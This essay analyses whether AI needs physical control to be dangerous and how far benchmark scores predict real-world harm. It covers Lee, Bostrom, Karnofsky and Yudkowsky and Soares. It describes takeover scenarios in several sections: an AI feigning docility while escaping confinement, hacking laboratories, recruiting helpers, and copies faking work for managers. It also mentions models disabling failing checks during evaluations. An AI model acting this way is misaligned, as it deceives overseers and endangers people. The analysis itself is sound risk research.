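# Whether AI must act in the physical world to be dangerous, and what benchmark scores say about real-world effect

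## What physical interaction, capability and benchmark mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents are software that runs on servers in data centres and produces text, images, computer code and commands to other programs. Researchers and commentators have long disagreed about whether such a system could do grave harm, and what it would need to do so. Some hold that intelligence gives a system little power if it controls no machines, factories or laboratories. Others think that an internet connection and a few human helpers would be enough. Still others expect the speed at which people and organisations change to adopt AI to matter more than what the technology can do. All of them rely on estimates of what AI systems can do, and many of those estimates come from benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. The dispute therefore also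 depends on how well a test score predicts results outside the test.

### The main terms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work. Chess shows how large that advantage could be. Timothy B. Lee's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023) gives Elo ratings of 3,500 for the strongest chess software and around 2,800 for the strongest human players. Under the Elo formula, a 700-point lead gives the stronger side an expected score of about 98 per cent. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in law, engineering and military planning as well as in chess.

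Artificial general intelligence is a lower bar. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The report's glossary separates cognitive tasks from physical ones. Neither definition requires a body, so both leave open how much a system without one could do.

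Direct physical action is action through machines that the AI itself controls, as when a program steers a warehouse robot. Indirect physical action works through people, or through equipment that others own and run, as when a program orders a parcel online and pays a courier to deliver it. Hacking can be either. In 2015 intruders broke into computers that controlled part of the Ukrainian power grid, and about 200,000 people lost electricity. Utility workers restored power within a few hours by bypassing the computers, according to Understanding AI. An AI that did the same thing as the intruders would be acting indirectly, because the utility still owned the grid and its staff could take back control. An AI that hijacked a drone and flew it would be acting directly.

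Capability means what a system can do under stated conditions, with given tools, time and help. A model that gets long multiplications wrong unaided but right with a calculator program has that capability only when it can use the program, so a claim about what the model can do is incomplete without the conditions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A simple example would be five hundred multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, scored by the percentage of right answers. Some writers call a single test a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole process of testing a model, while others call a single test an evaluation.

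### Three claims that sound like one

The sentence "AI needs the physical world to be dangerous" can express at least three different claims:

- **Claim A:** grave harm must at some point have a physical effect.
- **Claim B:** the AI must act directly, through machines it controls.
- **Claim C:** a lasting takeover requires control of physical production, including power stations, chip factories and the work of repairing them.

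Software can kill someone only if something happens in the physical world (A), but it does not follow that people are safe until they give it robots to control (B). An ordinary human case shows why.

In May 2006 a wave of violence hit the Brazilian state of São Paulo. Authorities attributed it to the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a criminal organisation whose main leaders were in maximum-security prisons. Adorno and Salla (2007), in *Organized criminality in prisons and the attacks of the PCC*, describe revolts in 73 prisons, attacks on police stations and banks, burning buses and a temporary standstill in the country's largest city. The leaders passed their orders to the outside by smuggled mobile phone, as a United Nations crime-prevention worker told the Los Angeles Times for *Inmates Unleash a Torrent of Violence on Brazilian City*; officials said that lawyers and visitors also carried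 messages. Human Rights Watch (2006) counted 41 police and prison officers and at least four civilians among the dead. (A much larger figure, 439, covers everyone who died by gunfire in the state between 12 and 20 May. The gang did not kill all of them: dozens of suspects died as the police regained control.)

Each of those deaths was a physical effect, which is all that A requires, but the men in the cells fired none of the shots. Someone can therefore cause physical harm without having the means of violence in hand. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes the same comparison with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

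The comparison is limited because Adorno and Salla describe a hierarchy of disciplined members who carried out orders without questioning them, and an AI system would not start with one. So B could still be true for a different reason, perhaps because nobody would follow an AI's orders for long and the equipment worth hijacking is too well protected. A alone cannot settle these factual questions, which require evidence about people and computer networks.

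A itself needs testing, because some harms begin as changes to information. If an intruder emptied a million savings accounts, or wiped a country's land register and its backups, nothing would be broken and nobody hurt, but the savers would be poorer and the homeowners could not prove what they owned. A defender of A might answer that such losses are grave only because somebody later goes without medicine or loses a house. That answer saves A, but if "physical effect" includes every later consequence for a human life, A rules out almost nothing that an AI could do from a keyboard.

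The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 shows how few steps can separate a computer attack from a physical shortage. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, hit the billing systems of a pipeline that carries gasoline from Texas to the south-eastern United States. The pipeline shut down for a few days, and several states briefly ran short of fuel.

A is false for theft and lost records on a narrow reading, but it is plainly true for mass death. Neither reading implies that an AI would need its own machines.

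C is a claim about what it takes to stay in power, and it is independent of B. A government can control a steel industry by directing the people who operate the furnaces, without any minister operating one, so C could be true while B is false. C also has no bearing on harms that are over quickly. If a system caused an epidemic, the harm would have happened even if nobody was left to repair the servers a year later.

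### Four levels of harm

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering for different sizes of harm. Four levels are worth keeping apart.

| Level | Meaning | What it requires physically |
|---|---|---|
| Serious damage | Large losses to people, firms or states, from which ordinary institutions recover | Possibly nothing at the outset; theft or erasure of data can be enough |
| Catastrophe | Mass death or the collapse of essential services, from which humanity could recover | A physical effect on a great many people, by any route; the AI need not outlast it |
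| Takeover | Lasting control of society by AI systems against human wishes, whether or not people die | A continuing supply of electricity, chips and repairs, through people or machines |
| Extinction | The death of all humans | A physical effect that reaches everyone, including those who survive the first blow |

Takeover is narrower than loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a scenario where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system could escape control in this sense without governing anything.

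The requirements differ by level of harm, and an argument that works at one level can fail at another. Lee considered the Ukrainian blackout, the Colonial Pipeline attack and the computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme in 2010. Even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, he wrote in Understanding AI, they would be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat". He may be right about extinction. But together those multipliers mean a thousand times as much harm, and a thousand times the Ukrainian blackout is 200 million people losing power. That is serious damage by any ordinary standard, and it could approach catastrophe if enough of it happened at once.

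The same essay contains the argument that an AI that killed everyone would lose the workers who keep its data centres running. This applies mainly at the upper levels. If it is correct, a system that needs to keep operating has a strong reason to keep people alive. This would not deter a system that does not plan for its own survival, or a human who uses an AI to do harm.

Extinction has the longest list of requirements. A team that included an author from the research organisation RAND, and whose work appeared in Scientific American, concluded that an AI would need four things: an objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because some people would survive the initial collapse, and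 causing extinction would then take further action. Serious damage requires far less. An AI that emptied bank accounts, for example, would not need to control missiles or keep operating after society collapsed.

The levels are not strictly ordered. A takeover could happen with few deaths, and a catastrophe could happen without any AI gaining lasting control. A "yes" or "no" answer to whether AI must act in the physical world to be dangerous is hard to assess without knowing which level of danger it refers to.

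### From a benchmark score to an effect on the world

Whatever the level, an estimate of danger needs some account of what present systems can do. Estimating danger from a test result involves inferring a capability from the score, success in real conditions from the capability, and an effect on the world from that success. Each of these inferences can be wrong, and the error can make the estimate of danger too high or too low.

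**From score to capability.** A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability. The training data may have included the questions, which researchers call contamination, or the model may have found a shortcut. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists models that searched for the answers online or disabled the checks they were failing. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. A score can also be too low, because a clumsy prompt, a refusal to answer or a badly configured server can hide an ability. Testers therefore run experiments to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Once most leading models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them.

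Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, is a more basic issue than these practical faults. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 53.4 per cent of them came with a justification of their construct validity. Repeating a test does not establish its validity because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can give the same score each time while leaving out much of the ability in question.

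**From capability to success in real conditions.** AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in slides for the World Bank. Real work involves missing documents, impatient clients and, in an attack, defenders who respond. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Test results can also mislead because some language models behave differently when cues in a task suggest a test. Tests can also understate real-world success, since a determined attacker may spend more time and money on a task than any tester did.

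**From success to an effect on the world.** To affect the world, a working system must also be used somewhere that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it and deciding to adopt them, and they expect each stage to have its own speed limit. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) restates the point that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace at which society is transformed. That fits a hospital, which must buy a tool, train staff and answer to regulators, better than it fits a thief, who needs nobody's approval.

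Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI needs more than capability to cause harm against human wishes. It must also have a propensity to use its abilities in that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. They emphasize how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. The same model could answer customers' questions in one company and manage cloud servers in another, with very different scope for damage.

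*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) expresses part of this chain as a formula:

Expected harm = B × C × S

B is the rate at which a model fails a safety benchmark, for instance by giving help it should refuse. C is the prevalence of the danger in real use, after several real-world discounts, and S is the severity of each resulting harm. Suppose a chatbot gives usable help with fraud on 20 per cent of test prompts, so that B is 0.2. Suppose also that one real conversation in 100,000 is with someone who would use that help to commit a fraud, and that each fraud costs its victim $50,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.00001 × 50,000, or ten cents per conversation, which is $100 million over a billion conversations. If the guess at C is ten times too low, the loss is $1 billion, and the benchmark score would not reveal the mistake. The formula is meant for estimating orders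 of magnitude. One weakness is that the factors can move together, since a chatbot that is good at fraud may attract more fraudsters.

The dispute about the physical world is largely about the last link of this chain, while the dispute about benchmarks concerns the earlier ones. Suppose a model breaks into 80 per cent of the computer networks in a test. If AI must act in the physical world to be dangerous, the result is little cause for alarm until the model also controls machines. If an internet connection is enough, the result could matter a great deal, and it becomes urgent to know whether the test networks were defended as well as real ones are. Settling one dispute is not much use without settling the other, and the evidence from benchmarks is weaker than the precision of the scores suggests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot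 reliably predict real-world utility or risk.

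## The view that an AI must control the physical world to be a grave danger

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, gave the fullest statement of this view in Understanding AI in May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to warn freely that AI might gain the power to enslave or kill people. Lee called that outlook "singularism", after Vernor Vinge's idea of a technological singularity and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", an AI or other entity that gains control over the world. He called his own position "physicalism", which holds that people can prevent a takeover by keeping firm control of power plants, factories, weapons and other physical assets.

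Like his opponents, Lee found it plausible that AI systems would learn to improve their own code and eventually match or surpass people at cognitive work. He disagrees with them about whether that intelligence would give the systems power, so better models alone do not refute his view.

### From an idea to a weapon

Lee argued that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI (one that pursues its own goals against its makers' wishes) would start with none of them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had suggested that the AI might get around this by inventing self-replicating nanotechnology or a virus, and win before people knew what was happening. Lee was surprised that the book spent less than three pages on how this would work, and he compared the idea with the history of an earlier superweapon.

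In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a powerful new kind of bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. Lee inferred that an AI with a brilliant weapon design would also need a large organisation to build the weapon, and would then struggle to keep control of it.

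The comparison is good evidence that inventors do not automatically control what they invent, but weaker evidence about an adversary, because Szilard was not trying to seize power. He was also one man, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an AI at once. Those copies could do much of the calculation and design, though none of the digging, welding or uranium enrichment. Some weapons also need far less industry than a nuclear bomb. Lee thought it conceivable that an AI could trick someone into synthesising a virus in an existing laboratory.

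In his other comparison, Lee imagined sending a modern human back 100,000 years. He argued that even an expert on modern weapons could not dominate a nearby Neanderthal tribe, because the traveller would starve, or the Neanderthals would kill him, before he could make a gun. Humans became powerful by forming larger societies, in which some people could specialise in mining, metalworking and, much later, building aircraft carriers. When a reader brought up the European conquest of North America, Lee replied in the comments at Understanding AI that the Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they met, but brought diseases and guns. He added that if they had arrived without guns, they would have needed decades to make any.

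An AI would be much better placed than the time traveller. It needs no food, anyone with the right hardware can copy it, and it would start inside a society that already makes guns and drones. If tools matter more than intelligence, that offers little reassurance, because the tools already exist and many of them run on networked computers. The traveller also has modern knowledge rather than a far better mind, so the thought experiment is weak evidence about what a large gap in intelligence would do.

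The entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, whom Lee quoted from a podcast, explained why the traveller would get stuck. Modern industry needs equipment of every size, from oil refineries down to scanning electron microscopes, and every tool depends on other tools. A chip factory, for example, needs precision machines, and the firms that make those machines need special alloys and lenses from other firms. This is a strong argument against building a separate industrial base quickly or in secret. It is much weaker against an AI that uses the existing base as a customer, because a customer can order a circuit board without owning a copper mine.

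### Helpers, repair crews and robots

An AI that cannot build what it needs must get people to build it. Lee doubted that it could, which is a testable claim about human behaviour. People trust old friends more than strangers and are easier to persuade in person than by phone or email. An AI might trick some gullible people into sending money or confidential information, but he thought it would need co-conspirators who would work on a project for months or years and hide it from friends and family.

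Hired workers do not need to be loyal, however. One reader pointed out that people with remote jobs can already pay others to do things in distant cities. The same reader cited the writer Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI systems could acquire enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Lee replied that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers would struggle to do this in secret. Almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but a global war requires heavier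 equipment.

This reply is better than the argument about loyalty because it would hold even for an AI that was rich and persuasive. But it covers only large, slow, visible projects, and a computer break-in or a small biology laboratory need not be any of these. It also assumes that the factory looks suspicious. An established arms company that used the AI for design and logistics would already have the permits, and its staff would expect to be making weapons. Lee acknowledged that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not.

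Lee argues that an AI that killed everyone would lose its own repair crews, because modern services need so much upkeep. Large staffs are constantly fixing electricity, phone networks and online services, even though these look automatic to customers. He wrote in Understanding AI that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, and so would any AI connected to it.

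Robots could not have replaced those workers in 2023. Lee noted that industrial robots were far fewer than human workers, and that the vast majority did one job in one factory. Few if any could mend an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and they needed people to repair them. He thought robots might be doing a large share of physical work in a few decades, so he concluded that a takeover, if it came at all, would be "a gradual, multi-decade process", with plenty of time to change course. That timing depends on a 2023 forecast about robots, and faster progress in robotics would shorten it.

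### Which claim the premises support

Lee's premises do not bear equally on the earlier claims that an AI must act through machines it controls (B) and that a lasting takeover requires control of physical production (C).

| Lee's premise | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power needs manpower, infrastructure and resources | C | Control through people who go on doing their jobs |
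| A new weapon needs a large organisation | A limit on what an AI could invent and build alone | Existing weapons, laboratories and computer systems |
| An AI could not recruit loyal helpers | Part of B | Helpers whom it pays, deceives or blackmails, and criminals who use AI for their own ends |
| Power and data centres need human staff | C | A takeover that keeps the staff alive |
| Robots are too few and too clumsy | C, while it remains true | Any route through people |

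The case for C is good. The case for B is incomplete, because B is true only if every indirect route fails, and Lee argues against just one of them in any detail. In his newsletter in 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, imagined an AI that had set itself up on stolen computing power and had goals in the physical world. To reach them, it would have to get robots or people to do the work. For B to be true, an AI must never be able to cause grave harm by using people.

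Lee wrote that a hacker who broke into the computers of a factory, a power plant or a military drone could do physical damage. The past attacks he listed reassured him because their effects were small and brief. But he also wrote that one of the most plausible existential risks from AI is that militaries would build increasingly automated drones or other killer robots, whose control systems would then go rogue or be hacked. An AI that starts with no machines could therefore take control of some by hacking them, so starting without any is a weaker protection than the first premise suggests.

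Lee's forecast that a takeover is decades away has a similar gap. It follows from slow progress in robotics only if a takeover has to wait for robots. An AI that ruled through frightened or well-paid officials could keep the human repair crews working, so Lee's timing depends on whether an AI could find and keep such officials.

### Keeping people in charge of physical assets

Lee therefore proposed limiting AI's control over physical systems. Computers that run power plants and pipelines should be "air gapped", or kept on a physically separate network controlled by workers on site. Military commanders should keep drones under the control of human operators, and other nuclear powers should match the United States' public commitment not to put AI in control of nuclear weapons. Self-driving cars might need a manual override, or a limit on how many are on the road. He thought it would be easier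 to limit the harm a hostile AI could do than to stop anyone from ever creating one, since terrorists, criminals and foreign governments would deliberately give some systems harmful goals.

Much of this advice is worth following whether or not Lee is right about superintelligence, because human attackers threaten the same equipment. Following it means giving up more once robots are useful. One reader at Understanding AI objected that restricting AI in the physical world would sacrifice large productivity gains, and that it would be cheaper to align AI systems with what people want. Another proposed that only an on-site operator should control a repair robot. A third doubted that anyone could enforce such a rule worldwide, because it is hard to tell whether a robot has a wireless connection.

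Lee conceded in the same exchange that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and that they might lack the foresight and discipline to avoid giving it that much control. His view therefore depends on people withholding physical power from AI, and a firm that can cut its costs by handing over control has a reason to do so.

### Later versions of the argument

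In November 2023 Lee shifted his emphasis from machinery to knowledge. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. Lee thought it entirely possible that AI systems will eventually outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, which is the weak thesis. He rejected the strong thesis that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so rapidly that it can take over the world.

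Lee's reason was that chess has simple, fixed rules, so more computing power keeps producing better play, while most important work depends on knowledge that people gain by trying things. Thomas Edison, for example, tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. Particular organisations, such as rocket companies and armies, hold much of this knowledge, and armies are unlikely to share what they know about weapons with a rogue AI. Lee expected many specialised systems with different strengths, and he suspected that on many tasks they would level off at around human performance once they had absorbed what people know. This last prediction is least convincing in mathematics, where a system can check a new proof without any experiment.

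When Lee raised the problem of trial and error in an interview with Bostrom, Bostrom answered that a more intelligent designer needs less of it. Such a designer could search a huge range of possible structures and pick one that would work even if some measurements were off, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Lee responded to this kind of argument in the comments at Understanding AI, writing that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it, because simulations rest on simplifying assumptions that only a physical test can check. A reader countered that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time, and that an AI could still need some tests and be dangerous, as long as it needed few enough to outpace people. Lee's argument shows that some tests will always be needed,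 but it leaves open how many and how long they would take.

By 2025 the argument no longer relied on robots. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Lee called power over the physical world the weakest link in their case. He cited the need for experiments and the "massive material disadvantage" that a rogue AI would have against governments and large corporations. He also argued that the first superhuman AI will probably be only slightly more intelligent than the best humans, and that competing companies will match it within months. That AI would then have to beat humans advised by the second-best AI.

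This version is stronger because better robots would not undermine it, but it requires AI advisers that people can trust. In the same review, Lee agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody will be able to design AI models that predictably follow human instructions. Those two positions are compatible if most copies are helpful most of the time, but harder to reconcile if similar training gives rival models similar faults. Lee's original essay avoided this difficulty by relying on locks, separate networks and human operators.

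Kaveh (2026) restates the physical argument in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, which criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills all humans by 2030. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, assumes that superintelligence is possible but objects that such stories treat the world like a computer that someone can hack. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material across the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that preparations for a synchronised worldwide attack would be hard to hide. The essay addresses extinction in the foreseeable future and largely leaves out smaller catastrophes.

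In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), the engineer George Hotz wrote, "You cannot take over the world with tokens," referring to the units of text that language models produce. He draws on experience at his company, comma, which ships a device about as complex as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, and chips warp in the oven. A boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make even though people are barely involved. Hotz still expects machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, to succeed humanity in the long term.

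How much delays of this kind would slow an AI depends on their length. A plan with twenty consecutive steps of three months each would take five years, which is far too slow for a takeover within weeks but much quicker than the decades Lee predicted in 2023. An AI also doesn't have to escape such limits to be dangerous, since its human opponents face them too. *what if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to the former White House adviser Dean Ball, makes this point, arguing that a dangerous AI would only have to be better than people, not all-powerful.

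## The view that an internet connection is enough

People who hold this view agree with Lee that an AI would have to change the physical world to defeat humanity, but they think a sufficiently capable system can begin without robots, weapons or factories because it can obtain all of them through a computer. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*.

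### Bostrom's superpowers and the stages of a takeover

Bostrom thought a test score would be little help in judging what a superintelligence could do. He wrote that if someone showed that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could achieve. He listed six tasks that would matter to a system seeking power, and called great skill at any of them a superpower.

| Superpower | What the AI does well | How it helps a bid for power |
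|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI and improving its own abilities | It can acquire skills it lacks |
| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting towards distant goals | It can overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | It can recruit helpers, sway governments or talk its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | It can take computing power, money, infrastructure or military robots |
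| Technology research | Designing advanced technology | It can create weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | It can buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. This makes part of his conclusion true by definition, since an AI that could out-plan, out-hack and out-invent everyone else put together would be hard to beat. It is uncertain whether any system would get that far ahead. If three companies had equally good systems, none of them would have a superpower in this sense. Bostrom therefore states his conclusion for an AI that has no intellectual peers and faces no effective safety measures.

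His takeover scenario has four stages. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence but still relies on its programmers for most of the work. Once it is better than they are at designing AI, its abilities grow very quickly. In the third stage it prepares in secret, pretending to be docile while it escapes any confinement and earns or steals money. It also starts to act outside the computer by hacking automated laboratories, persuading people to help or paying for services. In the last stage it no longer needs secrecy, and it might strike with a weapon it has already developed and hidden.

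Bostrom thought that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete the secret preparation. He gave Yudkowsky's example of an AI that orders DNA by post and gets someone to mix the vials, as a first step towards molecular nanotechnology. That estimate depends heavily on something like this being possible, because a single helper cannot build an arms factory. Bostrom also mentioned routes that need no new technology, such as hijacking political processes or hacking existing weapons, though he thought they might be unnecessarily slow.

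*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that humans dominate the planet because their brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals. Davis answered that much larger increases in brain size came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. One participant in the reading group wondered whether humans owe their position more to better ways of storing and passing on knowledge than to general intelligence. If so, the evolutionary record is weaker evidence about the effect of raw intelligence than Bostrom supposed. But this is little reason to think AI is less dangerous, because an AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge and can pass what it learns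 to its copies.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky set out a version of this view in 2022 that does not require superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he assumed a system that could do anything a human working remotely on a computer can do, and asked how many copies its developer could run.

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the system to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the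 world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

These are illustrative figures for a system that Karnofsky imagined arriving around 2036. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, the same budget would run about 30 million of them, still more than ten times the US armed forces. The conclusion therefore depends much less on the exact figures than on whether the copies coordinate. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the question of motive for later essays. A hundred million copies that mostly did what their users asked would add to the workforce without posing this threat.

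Karnofsky answers the objection that these AIs would have no bodies with a thought experiment. He imagines a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AIs.

He also says the AIs would want an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories and build military equipment, because people could attack or shut down the places that hold most of the servers. Human allies could own the property on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake the useful work that its managers expected to see. Even a single AI might hack enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some allies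 and start earning money. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting computers for financial trading.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on borrowed hands

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the same objection, that an AI stuck in a computer has no hands. They answer that humans have hands and that an AI can pay people to use them. To show how an AI could get the money, they cite Truth Terminal, a language model connected to an X account. It began asking for financial independence to rent its own server, and the billionaire Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Someone else donated another cryptocurrency, which the model promoted to its followers. When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the chapter, the model had 250,000 followers and holdings worth about $51 million on paper.

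They admit that most of the money would vanish if the AI tried to sell. The case still shows that a language model can attract funds and admirers without a body. It is weaker evidence about dangerous work, because giving money to an amusing account costs a billionaire little and breaks no law. Two examples in the book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, are weaker evidence too, because nobody involved had to keep a secret or harm anyone. Users protested in large numbers when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, and something a language model had written led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

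Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a data centre dropped into the year 10,000 BC might have trouble affecting the world, which is close to Lee's argument about the time traveller. They differ from him over how much the present economy would help an intelligent newcomer. Today an email can order cargo from the other side of the world, and companies are putting AI into phones, offices and robots.

### The argument in premises

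The three accounts share a short argument:

1. An AI with internet access can do whatever a human can do remotely from a computer.
2. A human working remotely can get other people to act, by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them.
3. People, and machines that run on networked computers, can move matter.
4. An AI can therefore have large physical effects without owning any machines.
5. A sufficiently capable AI, or a large enough number of them, would find a combination of such effects that defeats humanity.

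The first premise is nearly true of a system as capable as Karnofsky imagines, but a remote worker has a legal identity, a bank account and an enforceable contract as well as a screen and a keyboard. An AI would have to borrow or forge these, or do without them. Karnofsky notes that an AI could rent server time without anyone showing up in person, sign agreements digitally and pay in cryptocurrency. These methods would work for many purchases, but probably not for getting a licence to handle explosives. Whoever provides the AI's connection may also be recording what it does and may be able to cut it off.

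Money and messages can get people to act, so the second premise is true. But the argument needs a stronger premise, that they can get people to do the specific things a takeover requires, including some that are illegal, secret or suicidal. Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they write that an AI that can get humans to do a task has physical capabilities "as good as a human's". Someone who works through hired strangers has to wait for them, cannot see what they see, and risks one of them calling the police.

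If the first two premises are true, the fourth follows, since the third is hardly in doubt. The fourth is enough to refute the claim that an AI can have physical effects only through machines it controls. Most of the disagreement is about the step from the fourth to the fifth.

### What the crime boss comparison shows

*If Anyone Builds It* compares an AI to crime bosses who gave orders from prison, such as the PCC leaders in São Paulo. Those bosses already had an organisation that could punish people who disobeyed, and they were recognisable people with reputations. An AI that messages a stranger has none of these advantages, so the comparison shows that existing power can survive confinement, but not that someone can build such power from a cell.

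A gang leader who orders an attack on a police station needs followers who will knowingly commit a crime. An AI might instead split a project into jobs that each look innocent and give them to companies that already have trained staff. The AI can also copy itself, so it may be harder to isolate than a prisoner, whom guards can move to another cell. However, somebody usually has to put the pieces of the project together, and that person may realise what they are for.

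The police also regained control after the São Paulo attacks, so although the case is good evidence that an attacker can do serious damage through intermediaries, it is weak evidence that one could take over. Karnofsky's hostile planet is a closer analogy for an AI because its inhabitants start with no followers on Earth. However, nobody has ever observed such a conflict, so the comparison can test intuitions but adds no evidence.

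### From a possible route to a successful one

The existence of possible routes does not show that any of them will work. A plan with five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, succeeds only about 33 per cent of the time. Having many plans helps, since ten independent attempts with a 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But takeover attempts may not be independent. If the first failure leads the authorities to shut down the servers, the other nine never happen. On the other hand, a failed attempt that looks like ordinary fraud sets the AI back very little and may teach it something.

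The case for pessimism is therefore strongest where an AI can fail unnoticed and with little consequence, as it often can when looking for security flaws, and weakest where a plan needs a large purchase, a visible building or many people to keep quiet.

Bostrom answers criticism of particular plans by stipulating that the AI will not choose a plan so stupid that present-day humans can foresee its failure. He treats any concrete scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. This is a reasonable warning that a flaw in one scenario should not reassure us, but it also means that refuting any number of scenarios could not count against the conclusion that a takeover would succeed. A plan that nobody can describe is not evidence for that conclusion, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

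Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book instead offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments". *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* defends the pessimists but acknowledges that their reasons amount to a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence rather than a crisp deductive argument. That is a legitimate way to reason, but readers then need to know how strong each line of evidence is.

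### Predicting the winner without the moves

The best-known line of evidence comes from chess. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky observed that he could not guess the former world champion Garry Kasparov's moves but could predict that Kasparov would beat a weaker player. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. Someone playing Stockfish, a leading chess program, cannot say exactly how it will win but should still expect to lose. Likewise, a military adviser in 1825 expecting an attack from 2025 could not describe the weapons but should not expect to win.

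The reasoning is sound within limits, and it answers the claim that a takeover must be impossible because nobody can spell out the steps. A commenter in *SEQ RERUN: Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, pointed out that nobody can predict each toss of a coin either, yet everybody can predict that a long series will come out close to half heads. We can make such predictions confidently because we know how coins behave and have records of a great many games between strong programs and people, but we have no record of conflicts between a superintelligence and humanity.

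Lee objects in Understanding AI that chess has simple rules, lets both players see the whole board, and starts them with equal forces. A rogue AI would have to act on incomplete information and with inferior resources.

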